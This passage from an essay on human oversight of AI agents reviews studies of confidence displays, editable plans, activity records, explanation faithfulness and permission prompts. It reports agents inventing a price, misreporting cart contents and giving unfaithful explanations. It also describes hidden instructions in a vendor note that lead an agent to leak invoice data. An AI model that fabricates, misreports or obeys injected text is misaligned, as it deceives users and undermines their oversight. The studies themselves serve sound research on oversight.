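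Legible movement could help a driver who stands outside her car while it parks. If the car swings early towards one of two free spaces, she can tell which one the software has selected while there is still time to stop it. But in one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path passes much closer to an obstacle than the expected path, because the detour makes it easier to tell which of two goals is intended. In a car park, the clearer signal would not be worth the reduced clearance. Legible movement also helps the driver identify the car's goal only if she has thought of that goal, and it can't show her whether the camera has detected a child.

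### Displays of confidence and limits

A car can drive steadily down its lane while snow hides the lane markings from its camera. Since the car's movement gives no warning, the driver needs a display that shows how well the system is working.

*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) tested such a display with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw a continuous indication of how able the car was to keep driving, and a control group did not. On average, the drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, and they trusted the car less. They also spent more time looking at things other than the road.

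The researchers saw this last result as positive because these drivers could do other things and still take over in time. It also means the drivers relied on the display to know when to look up. If the car failed without its estimated ability falling first, for example because the software mistook a tyre track for a lane marking, they might notice later than drivers who had been watching the road.

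Pilots have benefited from a similar display. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions with an automated adviser. One group knew only the adviser's overall reliability, while the other saw its confidence change during the flight. The pilots with the changing display had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their response when it wasn't working. Pilots can't judge from an overall reliability figure whether a particular piece of advice is wrong.

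Showing operators more information could overload them, but the evidence is fairly encouraging. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments in which displays showed operators more of an automated system's workings. When operators responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, their situation awareness and performance tended to improve without extra mental workload. Results varied with the task, the type of system and how well the designers had built the information into the main display.

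A confidence display doesn't show what the system will do next. A parking assistant that shows 70% might be about to stop, turn or roll forward, and the driver would need to respond differently to each. The number can also be wrong, as with the coding agents in the previous section that greatly overestimated their success. Even an accurate number helps only if the person can do better than the system when its confidence is low. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports that in a study by Zhang and colleagues that varied the confidence of an AI's predictions, better-placed trust was not enough to improve the decisions people made with the AI's help.

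### Plans the user can edit

Software agents can describe their intentions more fully than a car can, and many show a plan before they begin. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) present *Magentic-UI*, an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research for studying how people work with agents. It can browse the web, run code and edit files.

The user types a task. If it is unclear, a coordinating agent called the Orchestrator asks her a question. The Orchestrator then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which she can edit directly or change by sending a message. If she asks for a laptop charger and the plan says to look on Amazon, she can replace that with the manufacturer's shop. Nothing runs until she presses a button or types "accept".

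Once the plan is running, a progress bar shows how many steps are complete, and the user can open each step to see the actions within it. The interface animates the agent's actions in a browser window just before they happen. The user can pause the agent, change later steps or operate the browser herself, then let the agent continue. The Orchestrator can also ask her for help, but it is instructed to do so only for clarification or after other agents have failed. Magentic-UI classes actions as always, maybe or never irreversible, and asks for her approval before consequential ones such as a payment. She can save a plan that worked and run it again, or run several tasks side by side.

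She has time to change the plan, but a step such as "book the shuttle" doesn't specify most of the details. The animation shows her the exact button only a moment before the click.

Mozannar and colleagues expect planning together to take less effort than correcting misunderstandings later, since a task may run for hours. They also hope joint planning will let the user watch the agent less closely. Watching less closely is safe only if the user can recognise a bad plan and the agent carries out a good one properly.

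### Does planning together produce well-placed trust?

He and colleagues tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model now several generations old. Participants worked through six simulated tasks, such as repaying a credit card, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan. Some could edit the agent's plan, while others had to accept it. Separately, some could check and change each action before it ran, while others saw the agent execute everything automatically. Combining these conditions produced four groups of about 60 people each.

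The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Trust counted as well placed if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted any other. Participants' trust was well placed about 50% of the time in all four groups, so editing the plan made no overall difference. Since three of the six original plans were flawed, someone who trusted every original plan would also have been right 50% of the time.

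Most participants seem to have done roughly that. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of judgements were well placed on the three tasks whose original plan was good, but only 3% to 27% were on the three with a flawed plan. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans looked plausible because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

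This measure is somewhat harsh. The plan for the credit card task counted as flawed, yet it led to a correct result in 66% to 78% of cases, so trusting it was often reasonable. But He and colleagues also measured whether participants trusted correct results and distrusted wrong ones, and again found no significant difference between those who had checked each action and those who had not.

Editing improved the plan for a currency exchange but made all three originally good plans worse on average. It also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Participants who could edit felt less confident about the plans, but their doubts did not fall mainly on the bad ones, where they might have been useful.

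This result differs from that of the transparency review, where extra information did not generally add to workload. Glancing at a well-designed display takes less work than checking every step of a plan and rewriting the wrong ones.

Checking individual actions helped in one task, where the agent often chose a trip to Japan that conflicted with the participant's instructions. When the agent acted automatically, only 3% to 6% of trips were correct. When participants saw each action and its details on a card and could correct it before it ran, 22% to 23% were correct, but most trips were still wrong.

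### Why an approved plan may not be followed

The agent also failed with good plans. Of the 717 cases He and colleagues examined in which the plan had the top rating, 235 (about a third) ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In almost all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. It chose the wrong kind of action in only 2.6% of them.

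These failures were possible because the plan was text and the agent still had to turn each step into an action. A step like "Book a morning flight" doesn't specify which flight. The software can also translate a step in a way the user doesn't expect. In the currency task, one step of the original plan called for two exchanges, but the software turned each main step into a single action, so only one exchange happened. None of the participants who couldn't edit this plan got a correct result, even if they could correct individual actions, because they couldn't add the missing exchange. Among those who could edit it, 10% to 13% succeeded.

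A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the rate of one third is weak evidence about current agents. But an agent still has to turn its written plan into actions, and circumstances can change after it writes the plan. A product may sell out, or a test may fail for an unforeseen reason. The user usually wants the agent to adapt in such cases, but if it orders a substitute, her approval of the original plan doesn't mean she would have accepted the change. She could instead approve limits that apply however the steps change, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted shops.

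Experienced programmers may overlook this gap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues which found that developers overseeing coding agents treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. The paper describes this, and the assumption that code is correct if it passes its tests, as shortcuts that favour efficiency. Treating a plan this way saves time when an agent usually keeps to its plans. It fails when the agent departs from a plan the programmer has already checked, because she has less reason to look again.

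Reviewing an agent's plan may not reveal mistakes the agent will make in carrying it out. In a study reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, used Magentic-UI and could review and edit its plans before letting them run. One task was to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe website. Five of the ten attempts that ran to completion gave wrong results, and in most of these the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section. A plan to search the site for appetizers would have looked fine to a reviewer because it would not have shown how far the agent would scroll.

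### What a preview needs to contain

He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the user is still editing the plan. If she changes a step, she can see how that affects what the agent will do. In the currency task, she might have noticed that two exchanges had become one.

To decide whether to intervene, the user needs to know what the action will affect and exactly what it will change. Exact details matter because many of the agent's errors were wrong details in the right kind of action. She also needs to know whether anyone can undo the action and how long she has before the commit point. The case for including these last two is based on reasoning about commit points, not on an experiment. The table gives two invented examples.

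| What the preview states | Warehouse order | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | White paint, from the usual supplier | The shared folder of test data, not the programmer's own copy |
| Exact change | Orders 400 tins; the usual order is 150 | Deletes 212 files |
| Reversibility | Free to cancel until dispatch, then a return fee | No backup, so permanent |
| Time left | Goes to the supplier on Friday at 4 p.m. | Waits until the programmer approves |

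Without the last row, an order that waits for the stock manager's approval may look the same on her screen as one that goes out on Friday. A driver beside a car that is parking itself has no time to read four lines of text, so the car must signal the most urgent information through its movement and perhaps a light or sound.

A preview can also go out of date. If a colleague adds a file to the shared folder after the programmer has read the preview, the same command will delete 213 files. The tool should generate the preview from the command itself, check it against the folder just before the command runs, and, if anything has changed, ask her again.

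## Explanations and activity records as aids to catching errors

After an embedded service proposes an order or finishes a task, the user has to decide whether the result is right. Many services offer an explanation to help her decide. It can help her predict what the service will do another time or spot a wrong output, or it can just make her more confident.

One explanation can have any of these effects. In the previous section's example, suppose the warehouse component explains the order for 400 tins of paint by citing unusually high sales over the past two weeks. The stock manager learns that recent sales strongly influence orders, so she can predict a large order after the next busy fortnight. If she remembers that one contractor bought most of the paint for a single job, the explanation also reveals the mistake. But if she has never heard of the contractor, the explanation sounds sensible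 and makes her more willing to approve a bad order.

### Why, why not and what if

A "why" explanation gives the reasons for what the system did. In the warehouse, the system proposed 400 tins because recent sales were high. A "why not" explanation gives the reasons it didn't do what the user expected, for example that the usual 150 tins would run out before the next delivery. A "what if" explanation gives the output for a different input. If the component ignored the past two weeks, it would propose 150 tins.

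The "what if" answer is the most useful of these to a manager who suspects the contractor's purchase, because it tests her suspicion directly, though she can ask the question only once she has that suspicion.

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, compared several types of explanation in a controlled study with more than 200 participants. Participants saw examples of a context-aware system, which responds to what it senses about its user's situation, along with automatically generated explanations. They then took a test of how well they understood the system. "Why" explanations improved understanding and strengthened feelings of trust. Participants who received "why not" explanations understood the system less well but still performed adequately.

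Better understanding and greater trust went together in this study. Greater trust is fine as long as the system is right, but the test measured understanding of how the system worked, so someone could do well on it and still accept a wrong output.

### Predicting a model and correcting it

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured it separately from people's ability to correct the model. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, a model that adds a fixed amount to the price for each unit of a feature, such as each bathroom.

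Some participants had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight features. Separately, some saw the amount the model added for each feature (a "clear" model), and others saw only its prediction (a "black box"). The models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the models.

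For each apartment, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw the real one, and then estimated the price themselves. In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the black-box eight-feature model. Following them would have helped, because on typical apartments the model was more accurate than the participants' own estimates.

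The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the bathrooms contributed $1,050,000 and the prediction was much too high. Participants with a clear model were shown the cause of this error on their screens, yet their estimates were closer to the wrong prediction than those of participants with a black box. A second experiment, with new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

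Participants may have overlooked the unusual apartment because they were busy with the model's numbers. In the fourth experiment, some participants read a note that an apartment was unusual, and the clear model's disadvantage essentially disappeared. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. This last result is weaker evidence because it compares different experiments, but it suggests that a stock manager might catch more mistakes by writing down a rough quantity before looking at the component's order.

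The effect on confidence was less consistent. In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people with the black-box eight-feature model did. The second experiment found no significant difference.

The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have immediately noticed three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. On the other hand, the entire rule fitted on one screen, and few embedded services have a rule that short.

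### Explanations and joint performance

An explanation might fail to reveal a rare, large error and still improve people's decisions overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for such improvements in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and provided 370 comparisons. To combine different measures, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

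People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). On the measures used in these experiments, giving the whole task to the stronger of the two would have been better on average.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Combinations also lost performance on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. They did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or image, although the gain over the stronger party was not statistically significant.

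Two tasks with the same experimental design show how relative ability can matter. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's answers on it. People judging hotel reviews would have scored higher, at 73%, if they had accepted every AI answer, so their corrections did more harm than good. This is a problem for users who rely on a service because it does the task better than they can.

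Neither giving an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. These are averages over many kinds of explanation and task, so a particular explanation may still help.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting errors from synergy, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. Synergy is a high standard that requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones unchanged. A user who catches some serious errors can still fall short of it by changing too many correct answers.

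In a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of comparisons that also measured AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

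This time, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger improvements over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. That doesn't show that explanations helped people find errors. A person who accepts every answer because the explanations persuade her will also do better than she would alone, if the AI is better at the task than she is. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory. They themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

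### Reading an agent's activity record

A software agent usually documents its work in an activity record, which lists its steps, reasons, sources and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people find errors using such records in three studies at Microsoft Research, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm.

The first study used the existing activity record in Magentic-UI and included the search for tuna appetizers described in the previous section. Participants ran three tasks at once, since people often leave an agent working while they do something else. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 gave a wrong result.

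Most of the wrong results came from a question about how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up as an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. In another task, adding a pizza to an online cart, one participant read in the record that the agent had added three items and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

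Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. They opened the details only if something in the result seemed wrong. This doesn't help them catch an estimated price, because it looks like any other price. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

#### Three shorter designs

In the second study, the researchers replaced the long record with three kinds of summary:

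- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short text justifying the result, with links from its claims to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the result must satisfy, together with the assumptions the agent made. For the aquarium, one assumption might be that the family lives outside Washington state.

The researchers prepared the summaries by hand. For each design, participants judged two wrong results and one correct one. They could always open the full record.

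| Design | Right judgements of wrong results | Right judgements of correct results | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong result often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart seems to have encouraged this because, like a written plan, it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried them out.

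The specification drew attention to the requirements the result had to meet, but some participants found it hard to connect with what the agent had done. Participants went back to the full record eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design. They disliked the full record most overall but ranked it best for checking results.

The comparison between designs is weak because each design came with different tasks, so the specification may have had errors that were easier to find. The percentages for wrong results also correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 right judgements out of 23.

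#### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Participants could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshots.

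Twelve new participants each used this interface for some tasks and the original record for others. Half of the results they checked were wrong. They had about five minutes per task and could use the web to check for themselves.

| | Original record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

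Participants were slightly more accurate with the new interface only because they wrongly rejected no correct results, compared with two when using the original record. The reported percentages and average ratings imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each.

When participants missed an error, they were more confident in their answer with the new interface. Its green ticks may be part of the reason, since they also appeared next to requirements that the agent's record wrongly claimed were complete. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and a correct sum gave them little reason to look for a source the agent had missed.

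#### What twelve people can show

A study with twelve participants can show that a problem occurs and help explain it. If people familiar with agents overlook an invented price while using a real activity record, designers have a reason to fix the record, even if nobody knows how common such oversights are. Interviews can also reveal reasons that a larger experiment might miss, such as people accepting a result because the steps looked sensible.

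Such a study can't measure a modest improvement precisely. For accuracy in the third study, the 95% confidence interval for g ran from −0.52 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain. Even the 41-second saving is uncertain, because its interval includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88), and it is based on only 11 judgements with each interface, of which one person could contribute two.

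By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a study would need more than 140 independent judgements of wrong results with each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70% in the share of errors caught. This study had 24. Its participants also knew they were there to check results, so they may have been more careful than someone using an agent at work.

### When a language model explains itself

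Even an attentive reader of an activity record can be misled if the agent's account is false. A language model produces each action through many numerical operations. When a user asks why it acted, it generates the answer in the same way, and that answer may not describe what led to the action. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the reasons that produced the output.

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, because the model takes it as input for what it writes next. But the answer may also be influenced by something the text never mentions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives examples from ordinary questions. Models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answered yes both times and gave a coherent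 argument for each answer, so at least one of those arguments can't be the real reason.

Another common test puts a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the hint, the researchers count its reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short text inevitably leaves out much of what happened inside the model, so an incomplete account is not necessarily false. But leaving out the factor that changed the answer matters a great deal to a user trying to catch errors.

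The user may also see only part of what the model wrote. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a model's thinking text and final answer can differ in faithfulness. A user who reads only the answer may therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned in its thinking.

#### Testing an explanation by prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) take a more practical approach in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one of their examples, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

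The researchers measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation provides:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, so the explanation removes 30% of their errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved prediction of its behaviour, with gains between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation can contain information about its workings that an outsider can't infer from its answer.

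But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every observer made a wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

The observers in this experiment were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested people, and they too predicted a model's answers better after seeing its explanations than before. Developers may also be able to make explanations more reliable. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) presents a training method that uses a model's observed behaviour to make its reasoning a better guide to what it will do in other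 cases.

Better prediction doesn't mean that people catch more errors. An explanation may accurately show that a model relies on recent sales, but a stock manager who thinks this rule is sensible will still approve the contractor's 400 tins. She also can't easily tell a misleading explanation from a faithful one by reading it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

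A programmer can catch some of an agent's errors by checking what it did before considering why. The tool that runs the agent's commands can log them and the files they changed, without relying on the model's description. If the agent reports that all tests passed but the log contains no test command, the programmer has found an error without having to decide whether the agent's stated reasoning was faithful.

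## Asking the user to approve each action

A permission prompt lets the user refuse a wrong command before the agent runs it, while a log reveals the command only afterward. When a coding agent chooses a command, the software that connects the language model to the programmer's computer checks it against a list of rules before running it. Some rules allow commands and others forbid them. If no rule covers the command, a prompt shows it to the programmer, who can approve it once, approve all similar commands from then on, or refuse it. The agent receives a refusal as new input and usually tries something else.

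Asking the user to approve each action is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation. The system waits at the commit point until she answers, so she can take an hour to think. But the prompt protects her only if she reads it, understands what the action will do and can easily refuse.

### Reading, understanding and refusing

Many users admit they don't read every prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. This decline in attention as prompts accumulate is called approval fatigue, and it is probably more common than reported, since people may not notice or admit it.

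Developers who are careful in other ways still seem to approve actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. They found that 64% often did so for at least one type. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. It was higher among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This may be because developers who approve freely run into more of these problems, and probably not because knowing about them makes people careless.

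Even a user who reads the prompt may not understand what the action will do. File edits often come with a view of the changed lines, but most prompts for commands show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper analyzed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions had run under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information; some reports fell into both groups.

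Sometimes a command looks harmless on its own, and the danger comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, and the user can recognise the problem only if she knows what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

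Refusing an action also takes more effort than approving it with one click, because the task may stall until the programmer explains what she wants instead. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers recommend letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out the whole approach. Without that choice, a programmer who refuses a command to delete a folder may soon have to refuse a different command that would also delete it.

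### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported a controlled test of permission prompts in its August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, another language model judges whether an action is safe, which replaces most of the agent's permission prompts.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with how auto mode handled the same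 commands.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the remaining counts can be calculated.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone.

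Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when the command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

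Data from real use also suggest inattention. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some time turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of plans. This difference is weaker evidence, because most commands are harmless and people may reject a safe plan if they prefer another approach. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

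#### How far to trust the result

With this many testers, chance alone could easily shift the 13.6% by about two points, but not by much more. The study setting is a bigger concern, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that nobody would let them destroy anything important. A programmer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of her own work. Still, the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues were describing their own practice, and for six of the seven types of action, the 32% who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than the others did.

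Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the test while making auto mode the default. The commands were clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier to detect than the mistakes agents usually make. Anthropic's earlier evaluation, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary internal use. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation using deliberately ambiguous requests, found that the check missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it doesn't review some file edits.

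In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people can't usefully approve actions all day. But he notes that the check let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation, especially of its resistance to attacks.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

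Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, over four times the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. They had only 18 prompts to read, in plain language, and more than a third described something they hadn't asked for. The two rates don't measure exactly the same thing, since a user might welcome some unrequested actions. In this group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But the difference suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

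For a second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions and approved the rest. The prompts described each action neutrally and didn't explain why the model had referred it to them.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action by hand. People in all three groups felt highly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a system protects them.

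### What experienced users do instead

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns, or single stretches of work by the agent, and experienced users interrupted about 9%.

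Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because what matters is whether someone can monitor the agent and intervene effectively.

The rise in interruptions may be partly due to users turning off approval prompts. A user who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse at the next prompt. Without prompts, interrupting is one of the few ways left to correct the agent. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the results.

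The increase is also small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave similar reasons. In that survey, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

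The higher interruption rate therefore suggests that experienced users steer the work more, but it doesn't show that they stop harmful commands in time. An approval prompt holds a command until the user responds. Without one, the agent keeps running until the user interrupts it, so a harmful command may run first.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued that a system should weigh the expected benefit of asking its user against the cost of interrupting her. A simple version for permission prompts needs four quantities:

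- p, the chance that the action would cause harm
- q, the chance that the user would catch it
- L, the loss if the harm occurs
- c, the cost of asking, including the user's time

Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With a prompt, harm occurs only if the user misses it, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L, but she also pays c. Asking is worthwhile when:

p × q × L > c

Suppose one command in a thousand would cause $5,000 of damage (p = 0.001, L = $5,000), and each prompt takes 30 seconds from someone whose time is worth $60 an hour (c = $0.50). If the user catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's test, the benefit of asking is $0.68, so asking is worthwhile. If the user catches only 5%, as testers did after 50 or more prompts, the benefit falls to $0.25, and the tool should not ask. The benefit equals the cost when the user catches 10% of dangerous commands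 (q = 10%).

If the command could instead cause $500,000 of damage to a live customer database, even a user who catches only 5% of dangerous commands should see the prompt, because its benefit is $25. But the expected loss is $500 without the prompt and still $475 with it. The rule only compares asking with letting the command run unchecked. For a risk this large, a backup or an outright ban would reduce the expected loss far more.

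Each prompt can also reduce the attention a user gives to later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a tool that asks its user about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred, and argues that designers should treat attention as a limited budget. In the $5,000 example, a user whose catch rate falls from 13.6% to 5% loses $0.43 of benefit on each later prompt. The cost of asking about harmless commands should include that loss and the cost of harmless actions the user refuses by mistake.

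By the same rule, a person adds little by reviewing every command that an automated check has already allowed. In Anthropic's test, the check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them (about 5%). If the check first removes 89% of the danger, p falls to about 0.00011, and the benefit of asking about a remaining command is roughly three cents.

These values are invented, and a real tool would have to estimate p and L for each command. Some losses are hard to quantify, such as a stranger reading someone's private messages. But rough estimates are often enough to distinguish a command that lists files from one that deletes them.

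A designer must also decide when to ask. Salerno and colleagues describe a study in which Zhou and colleagues treated this as a scheduling problem. The study's 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's progress at points during a task, not only at the end.

### Automated checks or better prompts

Most of the evidence suggests that users shouldn't have to approve every action. There is less agreement about whether automated checks should replace most approval prompts or designers should use fewer, more informative ones.

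#### Replacing most prompts

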